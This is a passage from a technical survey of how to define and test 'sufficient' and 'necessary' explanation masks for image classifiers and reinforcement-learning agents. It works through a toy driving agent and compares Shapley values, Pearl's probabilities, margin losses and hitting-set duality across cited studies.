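Bharti and colleagues tested their definitions on a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, trained on a public collection of 752,803 images. They optimized a separate mask for each scan over 1,000 steps. In one scan with bleeds in both frontal lobes, the necessary mask covered all the bleeds, and the network's output on the rest of the scan was about 0.64. The network gives the same output for the mean image, which is the pixel-by-pixel average of the training scans.

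If the target had been 0.5, the uniform output for a yes-or-no question, covering every bleed would not have been enough. The mask would have had to alter something else to lower the output by another 0.14, and that alteration would have become part of the explanation.

Still, 0.64 may not be the network's base rate. The experiment filled the hidden pixels from the mean image, so the baseline was the network's output for an average scan, not its average output over all scans. These can be quite different for a neural network. The fill values are also fixed, whatever the visible pixels contain, so the corollary about independence doesn't apply here.

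A second experiment, which used a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling, came closer to the corollary's conditions. The necessary mask covered the smile along with areas such as the dimples and eyes. Bharti and colleagues kept only the complement and had an image generator complete the face. Half of the completed faces had no smile. An uninformative complement should produce this result if about half of the faces in the data smile.

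### Shapley values for agents

Researchers who explain agents with *Shapley values* have used the average as their baseline since at least 2023. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For an agent, the players are the features of the state, and the amount to divide is the change in an action's probability when the agent goes from seeing no features to seeing all of them. A feature's Shapley value is the change in that probability when the feature becomes visible, averaged over every order in which the features could appear.

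The calculation needs a rule for what the agent does when it sees only some features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, proposed

π_V(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_V) π(a | s′)

where V is the set of visible features, s_V is their values in state s, and the sum runs over all states s′. The weight p(s′ | s_V) is the probability that the agent, following its usual policy, is in state s′ given those values. If nothing is visible, the weights are simply how often the agent visits each state, and π_V is the base rate.

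In an obstacle state, the toy agent's probability of braking is 0.262 with nothing visible and 0.91 with everything visible. When patches are revealed one at a time, the car or the sign, whichever appears first, raises it to 0.91, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.648 / 2 = 0.324, while scenery has a value of zero. Hiding one patch at a time had left the map for this state blank.

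In the 2025 version of the framework, Beechey and colleagues add a reason for choosing the average. They proved that π_V has the smallest expected squared difference from the agent's real policy of all policies that depend only on the features in V. Similarly, the mean of a group of numbers is the single value with the smallest average squared distance to them. They describe the remaining difference between the policies as a measure of how necessary the hidden features are.

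They also proved that a feature's Shapley value for any given action averages to zero over the states the agent visits. For example, when the toy agent's action is accelerating, the car patch and the sign patch each get −0.268 in obstacle states and +0.067 on a clear road, and 0.2 × (−0.268) + 0.8 × 0.067 = 0. If the baseline were 0.25, the two patches' values would instead add up to 0.316 on average. The patches would then get credit in individual frames for the agent's general tendency to accelerate, which no part of any one frame can explain.

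An agent that never varies its behaviour shows the difference clearly. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same averaging rule, and one of its Ms. Pac-Man agents took a single action throughout its recorded games. That agent's Shapley values were negligible. If an agent's output never moves from its average, an empty mask is both sufficient and necessary by the definitions with a tolerance. The empty mask would fail a test of uniformity, and the explainer would keep searching for evidence that the image doesn't contain.

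### Credit for features the agent ignores

Averaging over matching states can make a mask fail the necessity test even when it selects everything the agent responds to. Suppose a second toy agent brakes only for cars and ignores signs. Cars and signs still appear together, so every state that matches a visible sign contains a car, and the average probability of braking is still 0.91. A mask that selects only the car would therefore fail the test.

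Beechey and colleagues discuss avoiding this by filling in the hidden features from a randomly chosen state, without checking that they match the visible ones. Features that the policy doesn't use then always get a value of zero. But the method creates combinations that never occur, such as a sign with no car, and they argue that a policy's output for an impossible state can't be interpreted. They also reject a fixed placeholder for hidden features, because an agent that never encountered the placeholder in training hasn't learned that it means something is missing. They prefer matching states but leave the choice to the user. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes averaging over matching inputs as the standard choice in work on Shapley values more generally.

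Whether to use matching or mismatched states depends on what the test is meant to measure. Matching states show how well someone could predict the action from the complement, while mismatched states show whether the agent's network responds to the complement. For the agent that ignores signs, someone could predict the action very well from the complement, even though the network does not respond to it at all.

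### The cost of averaging

*BXRL* (2026) adapts the framework to any measure of an agent's behaviour, but exact calculation is feasible only for small problems. A state with n features has 2ⁿ possible sets of visible features, and each set needs its own average over states.

To get around this, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate the averages. It receives a state in which special values replace some of the features, and it tries to predict the agent's action probabilities in the full state. Many states look identical once some of their features are missing, so the network can't be right about all of them. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts their mean, which is exactly π_V. (The special values cause no trouble here because this network, unlike the agent, learns what they stand for.)

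In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the estimates had a mean squared error below 0.01. In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, training settled after about 1.2 million updates, but nobody could compute the exact values to check the result.

Images are harder still because, as Beechey and Şimşek point out, an agent's recorded experience in high-dimensional settings covers only a sparse sample of its possible states. A frame of 84 × 84 pixels has 7,056 features, and a recording may contain no other frame that matches its visible half. Qian and colleagues avoid the problem by having a network compress each stack of four Atari frames into 16 numbers. Their Shapley values can't serve as an explanation mask because they are for those 16 numbers, not for regions of the screen.

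## The view that the unselected region only has to change the decision

The uniform and base-rate views each specify an action distribution that the agent should return when it sees only the complement. On a third view, a region is necessary if the agent stops taking its original action once the region is gone, whatever it does instead. This is the everyday counterfactual sense of "necessary", as in "the driver wouldn't have braked if the road had been clear".

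If a is the action the agent took and s_c is the complement input, the condition is

argmax_j π(j | s_c) ≠ a

where argmax_j stands for the action with the highest probability.

Hiding both the car and the sign in an obstacle state makes the toy driving agent switch from braking to accelerating, so a mask that selects them both passes this test. The agent's new output gives accelerate a probability of 0.7, which fails a strict test of uniformity, and is 0.12 bits from the base rate. Only two of the eight possible masks pass, one that selects just the car and the sign and one that also selects the scenery, whereas six pass the sufficiency test.

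### Lowering the probability of one class

A bare change of decision gives gradient descent nothing to follow, since the top class either changes or doesn't. The loss that Dabkowski and Gal used for image classifiers lowers a probability instead. For a class y, it is

L(m) = λ₁ TV(m) + λ₂ AV(m) − log f_y(x_m) + λ₃ f_y(x_c)^λ₄

Here f_y is the classifier's probability for class y, x_m the masked image, and x_c the complement image. TV(m) penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values, and AV(m) is the average mask value. The third term rewards sufficiency, and the last lowers the probability of class y on the complement.

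Dabkowski and Gal set λ₃ to 5 and λ₄ to 0.3. The small exponent gives further reductions more weight when the probability is already low. A fall from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the last term by about 1.25, compared with 0.45 if the exponent were 1.

No other class appears in the last term. If class y has a probability of 0.01 on the complement, the loss is the same whether one rival class gets the other 0.99 or a hundred classes share it. (Their verbal definition is less clear about this. It says that removing the region should prevent "a confident classification", which could mean a confident classification as anything.)

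Their explainer takes a class as a second input and returns a mask for that class. When they always supplied the correct class, it learned to ignore this input and mask the most prominent object. So for 30% of training examples they supplied a class that wasn't in the picture and applied only the area penalty, so that the best mask was an empty one. VisionMask's entropy term has no such exemption for unchosen actions.

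### Pearl's probability of necessity

The theory behind this view comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, which Watson and colleagues compare with their own measures. Pearl's probability of necessity looks at cases where a factor x and an outcome y both occurred, and asks how likely it is that y would not have occurred without x:

nec(x, y) = P(y′ if x were absent | x, y)

where y′ means that y does not occur. His probability of sufficiency looks at cases where neither occurred, and asks how likely it is that adding x would have produced y.

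In an obstacle state, the toy agent has eight possible sets of visible patches, assumed here to be equally likely. In four of them, the car is visible and the agent brakes. Hiding the car stops the braking in only two of those four, because the sign is visible in the other two. Pearl's necessity for "the car is visible" is therefore 1/2. Watson and colleagues' measure, the share of braking cases in which the car is visible, gave 2/3. For "the car or the sign is visible", both measures give 1.

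Watson and colleagues prove that Pearl's necessity is a kind of sufficiency, in which the absence of the factor is sufficient for the absence of the outcome. For example, hiding the car and the sign is sufficient for not braking. Accelerating, turning left and turning right all count as not braking, so this view doesn't constrain how the agent divides its probability among them.

They use yes-or-no outcomes throughout, arguing that every explanation contrasts a fact with an alternative. For example, a loan applicant probably cares more about why their credit score is below 700 than about why it has its exact value.

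### Probabilities for masks

Ma and colleagues adapt Pearl's probabilities to masks in *Beyond Sufficiency*, which explains classifiers of time series such as heart recordings. They fill hidden values at random, drawing each one independently from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the training data at that time step. Let ŷ be the original prediction, ŷ_m the prediction from the selected region and ŷ_c the prediction from the complement. Then

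- the probability of sufficiency is PS(m) = P(ŷ_m = ŷ | ŷ_c ≠ ŷ)
- the probability of necessity is PN(m) = P(ŷ_c ≠ ŷ | ŷ_m = ŷ)
- the probability of both together is PNS(m) = P(ŷ_m = ŷ and ŷ_c ≠ ŷ)

PNS equals PN multiplied by the probability that ŷ_m = ŷ, so it can't exceed PN. By the same reasoning it can't exceed PS.

Suppose random filling puts a car in the toy agent's hidden car patch 20% of the time and, independently, a sign in the hidden sign patch 20% of the time. If the mask selects both patches, the agent always brakes when it sees the selected region. On the complement, both patches are empty with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so PN and PNS are 0.64. Even the best mask scores below 1 because the filling sometimes puts an obstacle back. If the mask selects only the car, the sign keeps the agent braking, and PN and PNS are 0. A mask of the whole input scores the same 0.64 as the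 two-patch mask, so this view needs a size penalty as much as the others do.

Ma and colleagues motivate their method with a classifier that detects heart attacks from two signs, a raised segment in some channels and a matching dip in others. They write that either sign alone preserves the prediction, but that hiding the raised segment changes it and hiding the dip does not. These claims are hard to reconcile, because hiding the raised segment leaves the dip visible. Both can hold only if something else in the recording counts against a heart attack, so that the dip is enough when everything else is hidden but not when only the raised segment is hidden.

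For some classifiers, adding pixels to a set that is sufficient for a decision can change that decision. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more from the same picture changed the answer to a kind of newt.

### Training masks for necessity

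Ma and colleagues found it too costly to maximize PNS directly, so their method, TimePNS, trains in two stages.

1. An explainer learns a small, smooth mask that preserves the classifier's output. Alongside it, a second model learns to compress the series into a few hidden factors and to predict how each factor affects the others, both immediately and later.
2. The method changes one factor at one moment, works out the effects on the other factors, and turns the result back into a complete series. It then measures how far the probability of the original class falls. These falls train a gate that passes on the factors that matter, and the gate's output helps the explainer refine its mask.

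The second stage works on hidden factors because changing raw values can produce a series unlike any real one. It is trained on how far one probability falls, as in Dabkowski and Gal's loss, not on whether the decision changes. It also tests factors one at a time, so it could miss evidence duplicated across two factors.

On three artificial datasets with known answers, TimePNS ranked the true regions best overall, scoring 0.746, 0.919 and 0.857 out of 1, against 0.688, 0.896 and 0.832 for the best competing methods. On each dataset, though, at least one other method recovered more of the true region. One might expect this from a method that removes inessential parts, and TimePNS may sometimes remove too much.

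On real data, Ma and colleagues compared the positions that only TimePNS selected with those that only a rival selected. Replacing the TimePNS positions changed the classifier's output more in five of six comparisons. In one epilepsy recording, the masks from TimePNS and two rivals all preserved the prediction. Removing the selected regions lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.740 for TimePNS, and by 0.514 and 0.001 for the rivals. A sufficient mask may therefore matter very little to the decision, although this is a single recording that Ma and colleagues chose as an illustration.

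*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* uses a similar score for whole regions. It chooses the input region A and the output region B to maximize

(share of inputs inside A with outputs in B) × (share of inputs outside A with outputs outside B)

For the toy agent, A could be "a car or a sign is present" and B could be "the probability of braking is at least 0.8". Both shares are then 1, and all that matters about the agent's behaviour on a clear road is that the probability of braking is below 0.8. The method gives A a simple curved boundary, such as an ellipse, and learns both the boundary and which features to use.

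On four datasets of yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, the new method's products were 0.988, 0.982, 0.950 and 0.750, the highest of the 18 methods tested. The comparison favours the new method because it was trained on this score. Some of the other methods select features rather than regions, so the researchers first had to convert their results into box-shaped regions.

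### Removing objects from an agent's view

Zuo and colleagues train VisionMask for uniform outputs, but their demonstrations fit the counterfactual view better. In one *Super Mario Bros.* frame, Mario moves left to avoid a piranha plant. When they erased the plant, which VisionMask had highlighted, the agent jumped right instead. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, erasing a shark changed the agent's action from moving down and firing to moving down and to the right. In the racing game *Enduro*, erasing most of a right-hand bend made the agent steer left. They treat each new action as evidence that the erased object caused the old one, and they don't ask whether the agent had become undecided.

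But these examples don't refute the uniform view. Zuo and colleagues report which action the agent took, but not its probability. They also erased particular objects rather than everything the mask selected, so the rest of the selected region may still have favored jumping right.

Another *Seaquest* example shows that erasing something can also add evidence. When Zuo and colleagues erased half of the oxygen bar, the submarine stayed on the surface. A half-erased bar looks just like a half-empty one, so the agent probably responded to low oxygen rather than to missing information.

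An unselected region that changes the decision is a good counterfactual in the sense of *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), which describes counterfactual explanations as similar states where the agent would act differently. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise defines a necessary explanation as a minimal set of elements whose *modification* changes the outcome of a failed run. Someone who wants to prevent the failure needs to know which change would prevent it, and an undecided system would be of little use to them.

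### Actions that no removal can change

This view doesn't account for the toy agent's behavior on a clear road. Hiding patches never changes its action, because a hidden patch looks like empty road. No region therefore counts as necessary, even though the agent accelerates only because it sees no obstacle.

Kelly and Chockler define a necessary explanation as a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class. They say that one always exists because the whole image can serve if nothing smaller does, but that requires the classifier to give a fully masked image a different class. For the toy agent, the equivalent condition fails in four states out of five.

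*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) avoids the problem with a definition that doesn't rely on a single filling. A set of features is a necessary reason if the decision changes whenever those features all take other values. On a clear road, the only other thing the car patch can contain is a car, which would make the agent brake. The empty car patch and the empty sign patch are therefore each a necessary reason. The definition is practical for a few features with a few values each, but a patch of pixels has far too many possible contents to check.

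### Near ties and artefacts

The main objection to this view is that a tiny change in the action probabilities can change the decision. Suppose an agent gives braking a probability of 0.41 and accelerating 0.40, and hiding some scenery swaps the two numbers. The scenery then counts as necessary, even though the KL divergence between the outputs is only about 0.0004 bits. Agents have such near ties more often than most classifiers do. Conversely, a region whose removal makes braking much less likely doesn't count as necessary if braking is still the top action.

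Watson and colleagues found a similar case in a classifier of film reviews. It labelled the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative, but replacing any one of four words with a placeholder for unknown words made the label positive. The number of necessary words reflects how close the classifier was to changing its answer more than it reflects anything about the words themselves. The classifier also treats the placeholder as positive, so Watson and colleagues used the word "plate" instead for another review. Some of the changes may therefore have come from adding the placeholder rather than from removing the original words.

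Images have the same problem. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that makes an almost invisible change to a picture of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognizing the cat. They discourage such artefacts by penalizing jagged masks and randomly varying the fill during training.

### Margins and named alternatives

One reply to the problem of near ties is to require a clear change. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, explain networks that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. Their loss for the complement is

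L_c = max(0, γ + p_y − p_other)

where p_y is the probability of the original label and p_other is that of the strongest other label. With γ = 0.5, as in their experiments, the loss reaches zero only when another label leads by at least 0.5. The table applies it to several outputs that an agent might give on the complement after braking on the full input.

| Output (accelerate, brake, left, right) | Entropy | Is brake still the top action? | Margin loss |
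|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.58 | Yes | 1.38 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | Tied | 0.50 |
| 0.41, 0.40, 0.095, 0.095 | 1.70 | No | 0.49 |
| 0.566, 0.262, 0.086, 0.086 (base rate) | 1.58 | No | 0.20 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 | No | 0 |

The margin solves the problem of the near tie, which now scores almost as badly as a uniform output. But it also penalizes the base rate, which is what an uninformative complement should give when the output is averaged over matching states. To reach zero loss, the complement would have to contain some evidence against braking. A margin therefore makes the change in decision more convincing, but it sometimes rewards a mask for leaving evidence in the complement.

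Tan and colleagues also tested a method trained only to change the prediction, using molecules in which one known structure, nitrobenzene, determines whether the molecule causes mutations. The method changed the prediction for 96% of molecules, but its selected bonds alone preserved the prediction for just 7% and covered only 39% of the known structure. Breaking a few bonds was enough to destroy the structure, so the training objective did not reward selecting the rest. Their own method, which adds a sufficiency term, changed the prediction for 97% of molecules, and its selected bonds alone preserved the prediction for 100% and covered 89% of the structure.

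Another reply is to name the new decision, so that people can judge whether the change makes sense. Kelly and Chockler do this with the *inverse classification*, their term for the class a classifier gives an image after the pixels that were both sufficient and necessary are removed. In one picture, the class changed from colobus to guenon, another kind of monkey. They conclude that the classifier had used the missing pixels, around the muzzle, to tell the two monkeys apart. They could not have learned this just from knowing that the class had changed or that the output had become more spread out.

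The new label alone doesn't show how confident the classifier is in it, though. Kelly and Chockler's definition allows for a minimum confidence on both the selected region and its complement, but their published algorithm checks it only on the selected region. One classifier mistook a picture for an ox with a confidence of 0.29, and without the selected pixels it answered "moped" with a confidence of only 0.13.

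## The view that sufficiency is enough

A driver who says they braked because of the car in front has given a good reason, even if a warning sign would have made them brake anyway. Some researchers apply the same standard to masks. They look for a small region that is enough to reproduce the model's output, without putting any condition on the unselected region.

### Completeness and soundness

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, find masks for image classifiers this way. For an image x and a label a, they minimize

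L(m) = E[ −log f_a(x_m) ] + λ_TV TV(m) + λ₁ × (sum of the mask values)

Here f_a is the classifier's probability for label a, and TV(m) again penalizes jagged masks. The method makes the masked image x_m by filling the unselected pixels from a random training image, so the selected pixels have to produce the label despite whatever the other image shows. The loss resembles Dabkowski and Gal's without the term for the complement, and according to a footnote, the method has no "smallest destroying region" component.

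They worry that a mask can create evidence as well as reveal it, because the position of the hidden pixels can itself influence the classifier. In one example, a network gave a picture of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog", but they found a mask that raised the average probability of "frog" to about 0.71. A sufficiency test alone would accept that mask as evidence of a frog.

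They therefore borrow two ideas from logic, where a proof system is *complete* if it can prove every true statement and *sound* if it can't prove a false one. To score a mask for label a, they show the classifier only the top-ranked pixel, then the top two, and so on up to the whole image, with the other pixels greyed out. If g_a is the average probability of the label over all these images, then

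completeness = min( g_a / f_a(x), 1 )

soundness = min( f_a(x) / g_a, 1 )

with a floor for very small probabilities. A method's overall score uses the worst label for each image and averages over images.

For one photograph, the classifier gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13. A lightly smoothed mask for that label had an average of 0.29, so its soundness was about 0.45. A stronger smoothness penalty lowered the average to 0.15 and raised the soundness to nearly 0.9.

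On 1,000 images from ten classes, Gupta and colleagues' method scored 0.84 for both completeness and soundness. Phang and colleagues' masks scored 0.71 for completeness and 0.84 for soundness, but their method returns the same mask for every label, which makes high soundness easy to achieve. When Gupta and colleagues learned their masks at full resolution instead of enlarging coarse ones, completeness rose to 0.86 and soundness fell to 0.58. Earlier researchers had mostly justified smooth masks as a way to avoid artefacts.

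Soundness compares labels rather than regions, so it doesn't replace the complement test. Suppose a heat map for the toy driving agent ranks the car first and the warning sign last. In an obstacle state, the agent brakes with probability 0.91 whether it sees only the top patch, the top two or the top three. The map therefore gets perfect scores for completeness and soundness on braking, even though the agent would still brake if the car were hidden.

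The method did poorly on a deletion test, which hides the top-ranked pixels first and measures the average probability that remains. It scored 0.50, where lower is better, while random rankings scored 0.45. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the missing complement term, but they also argue that a test on which random rankings do so well isn't very informative. Their argument is only partly convincing, since Phang and colleagues' masks scored 0.41 and the best method scored 0.37.

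### The smallest region that preserves the output

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, defend the omission more directly. Their method, SEAMS, looks for the smallest region that preserves a chosen output of a fixed network. The output can be one class's probability or the network's internal summary of the whole image. If g(x) is that output for the original image, the loss is

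L = E[ ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² ] + λ_α α

The altered image x̃ keeps the selected pixels and replaces the rest with a mixture of a distorted copy and a blurred copy of the image. The method also randomly shifts, rotates and recolours x̃ so that the mask can't depend on one exact view. The budget α sets how much of the image the mask may select. The method learns α along with the mask, and λ_α is 2.

Suppose the car and the sign each cover a tenth of the toy agent's frame, hidden patches look like empty road, and g is the probability of braking. The losses, ignoring the random alterations, are then:

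- nothing selected: (0.91 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.66
- the car alone, or the sign alone: 0 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.20
- the car and the sign: 0 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.40

The two single-patch masks tie for the lowest loss. Adding the second patch doubles the loss, so SEAMS would mark only one patch.

The same thing happens in photographs of a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, where SEAMS tends to mark one or a few of the objects. Trędowicz and colleagues call this "not a limitation but a direct consequence of the sufficiency formulation". The classifier needs only one strawberry to recognize strawberries, so a mask that covers one meets their sufficiency criterion.

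SEAMS does very well when tested for sufficiency. With the top 10% of pixels kept and the others filled in from their surroundings, one network still gave the original class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the next-best method. When the top-ranked pixels were removed first, a test where lower is better, SEAMS came fourth of ten methods on the same network. The class kept an average probability of 39.7%, compared with 23.2% for the two best methods. This would be expected if the rest of the image often holds a second copy of the evidence. The SEAMS paper explains the result by saying that the removal test measures a different property, namely how strongly a method concentrates importance in a few pixels.

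The masks are also fairly stable. In repeated runs on the same network, two masks shared about 60% of their combined area. But every run starts from the same uniform mask and differs only in its random distortions, so this agreement doesn't show that the marked region is the only sufficient one.

### Duplicated and joint evidence

The toy agent has *duplicated evidence* for braking, because either the car or the sign is enough. Only a mask that selects both therefore passes a complement test. A second agent might have *joint evidence* and brake only when it sees both. The table compares the two agents in an obstacle state, where a hidden patch again looks like empty road.

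| | Duplicated evidence: brakes if it sees either | Joint evidence: brakes only if it sees both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking, only the car visible | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Probability of braking, only the sign visible | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Probability of braking, both visible | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Probability of braking, neither visible | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {car}, {sign} | {car, sign} |
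| Minimal sets whose removal changes the action | {car, sign} | {car}, {sign} |
| Smallest mask that passes both tests | {car, sign} | {car, sign} |

With joint evidence, dropping the complement test loses nothing, because the only minimal sufficient mask already selects both patches, and hiding either one stops the agent from braking. The views differ only when evidence is duplicated.

But the last row counts against the complement test. A mask that passes both tests is the same for both agents, so it can't show whether the agent needed both patches or just one. A sufficient mask of the car alone does show that the first agent didn't need the sign.

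### How sufficient sets and change sets are related

The sets in the table swap places between the two agents, and this is a general rule under the strict definition of sufficiency, which requires the decision to stay the same whatever the other features contain. A *change set* is a set of features for which some new values would change the decision. A set is therefore a change set exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient.

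One set *hits* another if they share at least one feature. Every change set must hit every sufficient set, because a sufficient set that kept all its values would fix the decision. Conversely, any set that hits all the minimal sufficient sets is a change set, because the features outside it don't contain a complete sufficient set. The minimal change sets are therefore the minimal sets that hit every minimal sufficient set. Likewise, the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that hit every minimal change set.

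*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this duality for classifiers from an older result about contradictory sets of logical formulas. Bassan, Amir and colleagues use it to explain agents that control a robot in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023). They note that finding the change sets first, and then the sets that share at least one element with each of them, is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly.

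For the first toy agent, {car, sign} is the only minimal set that hits both {car} and {sign}. For the second, {car} and {sign} each hit {car, sign}. On a clear road, the first agent has joint evidence too, since it accelerates only when neither patch contains an obstacle.

Masks with a fixed fill value don't always follow the rule. In Kelly and Chockler's example, adding a few pixels to a region sufficient for "ladybug" changed the answer to a newt. So hiding everything except the region and those extra pixels changes the decision, even though it leaves the sufficient region unchanged. Kelly and Chockler also point out that computing the strict sets is practical only for simple models, which rules out most image classifiers.

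The duality also limits what a complement test can show. Bassan and colleagues describe a small network with three inputs that are all 1. The first two inputs together are sufficient for its decision, and so is the third alone. A mask of the second and third inputs passes both tests because the third is sufficient and the first, the only input outside the mask, is not. Yet the first input belongs to one of the two sufficient sets. A mask that passes both tests is guaranteed to contain one complete sufficient set and at least one input from every other, but it may omit some of the inputs in those other sets.

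### Brain scans and smiling faces

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* provides the best experimental evidence against relying on sufficiency alone. It measures necessity by how close the output on the complement comes to a baseline. Bharti and colleagues made separate sufficient and necessary masks for a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient masks marked one or two bleeds but never all of them, while the necessary masks covered at least part of every bleed. In the scan with bleeds in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask marked only those on the left.

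A doctor who saw only that sufficient mask couldn't tell whether the network had responded to the bleeds on the right. Established saliency methods wouldn't have helped either, because in a test on 20 scans, several methods found sufficient regions but none found necessary ones.

They also prove a version of the hitting rule for outputs that vary by degrees. If the model's output on the full input is more than 2ε from its baseline, an ε-sufficient set and an ε-necessary set must overlap, as long as at least one of them keeps its property when more features are added. Suppose the sufficient set does. If the two sets didn't overlap, the complement of the necessary set would contain the sufficient set, so the output on that complement would be within ε of both the original output and the baseline. This is impossible if they are more than 2ε apart. The result matches the brain scans, where the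 two kinds of mask shared some of the bleeds.

In their experiment with a smile-detecting network, Bharti and colleagues hid the region marked by the necessary mask, and the image generator completed half of the faces without a smile. The sufficient mask marked only the smile, and when they hid just that region, the generator consistently drew a smile again.

The faces are weaker evidence than the scans. The generator could draw the smile because dimples and smiles go together in real faces. The network then received a completed face with a smile, and it may have responded only to the mouth. The experiment shows that the complement contained clues to the decision, but not that the network used them.

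### How often images contain several sufficient regions

The choice between the two standards matters mainly when evidence is duplicated, which happens in real images. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images where a small patch was enough for the classifier, but removing the patch did not lower its confidence.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for such cases in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and looked for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. Their widest search found two or more sets with no squares in common in about 18% of images, and in about 31% if two sets could share one square. (They also report an average of nearly two separate sets per image,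 which is hard to reconcile with the 18%.)

A later search without a fixed grid found many more. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, tested a different classifier on 3,923 ImageNet images. At the same 90% threshold, 48% of the images had at least two sufficient regions that didn't overlap. When a region only had to produce the same top label, at any confidence, the share rose to 92%. This second test is easy to pass, because the top label can have a probability below 25%.

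The count also depends on the network. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) found that the average number of minimal sufficient sets per image ranged from about 7 to 13 across 13 networks, although the sets could overlap. They call a network *disjunctive* if it can rely on any of several small combinations of squares, which resembles duplicated evidence. In the networks they call *compositional*, many squares each add a little to the confidence, so removing a few lowers it only slightly. Neither toy agent behaves like that, since both switch from braking to accelerating all at once.

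All of these figures come from image classifiers rather than agents, and they vary a lot with the threshold and the search. Even the lowest, 18%, is too high to dismiss duplicated evidence as a rare exception.

### A short reason or a full list

Supporters of this view want an explanation to give a short reason that was enough for the decision, while opponents want it to list everything the agent could have relied on.

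The short reason is easier to read and often all someone needs, but it can hide a problem. Chockler and colleagues show a picture that a classifier labelled "tennis racket". Two of the sufficient regions they found contained part of the racket. A third contained part of the player's shorts, and the classifier was slightly more confident of "tennis racket" given the shorts (0.25) than given either piece of the racket (about 0.23). Someone who saw only one of the first two regions would have had no reason to doubt the classifier.

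One large mask that passes a complement test would probably include some of the shorts, but it wouldn't show that they were enough by themselves, as a list of the separate sufficient regions would. That list also includes every feature that a list of minimal changes would, because, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set. But the list can be long, since the number of sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

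Showing several regions seems to help people predict what a classifier will do. In a study with 100 participants, Shitole and colleagues hid different parts of an image and asked which version the classifier would score higher. People who saw a diagram of several sufficient regions and the effect of removing each piece answered more questions correctly than people who saw a single saliency map. As a compromise for a single image, Kelly and Chockler separately mark the pixels that are sufficient and those that make the explanation both sufficient and necessary.

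If someone asks what was enough to make the toy agent brake, "the car" is a complete answer. But an engineer who wants to know whether the agent would still brake if the camera missed the car also needs to know about the sign.

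## The view that no newly trained predictor should recover the decision from the unselected region

An agent can ignore part of its input even though that part predicts its decision. For example, the toy agent brakes only for cars and ignores the signs that always appear with them. A mask that selects only the car is complete if it is meant to mark the information the agent *uses*, but not if it is meant to mark all the information *available* about the agent's decision.

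Feeding the unselected region to the fixed agent tests only whether the agent uses that region. If the output is uniform in every state, the agent isn't reacting to anything there, but the region may still contain plenty of clues to the agent's decision. To test for such clues, someone records the agent's action in many states, hides the selected region in each, and trains a new network to predict the action from what remains. On the strictest view, this network should do no better than guessing from the base rates of the actions.

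If the new predictor gives the recorded action a probability p̂, its loss is −log₂ p̂. The lowest average loss it can reach is the *conditional entropy* H(A | C), the uncertainty about the action A that remains once the complement C is known. A predictor that sees nothing can't do better than H(A), the entropy of the base rate. The difference is the mutual information:

I(A; C) = H(A) − H(A | C)

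For the agent that ignores signs, H(A) is 1.58 bits. If the mask selects only the car and a hidden patch looks like empty road, the agent's own output on the complement is the same in every state, so it gives no information about the action. A new predictor given the sign can lower its loss to 1.20 bits, a gain of 0.38 bits, which is as much as it could get from the whole frame.

The fixed agent computes its output from the unselected region, so the output can't contain more information about the action than the region does. A good result from the new predictor proves that the information is there, but a poor result is weaker evidence that it's absent, because the network may have been too small or trained on too few examples.

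### Three networks and three conditions

The best-known version of this view comes from text classification. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, studied systems in which a *selector* picks a few words from a text and a *predictor* guesses the label from those words alone. The two networks train together. If X is the text, Y the label, R the selected words and Rᶜ the rest, they want the selection to meet three conditions:

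- *Sufficiency*: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)
- *Comprehensiveness*: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h
- *Compactness*: Σ Zᵢ ≤ s and Σ |Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c

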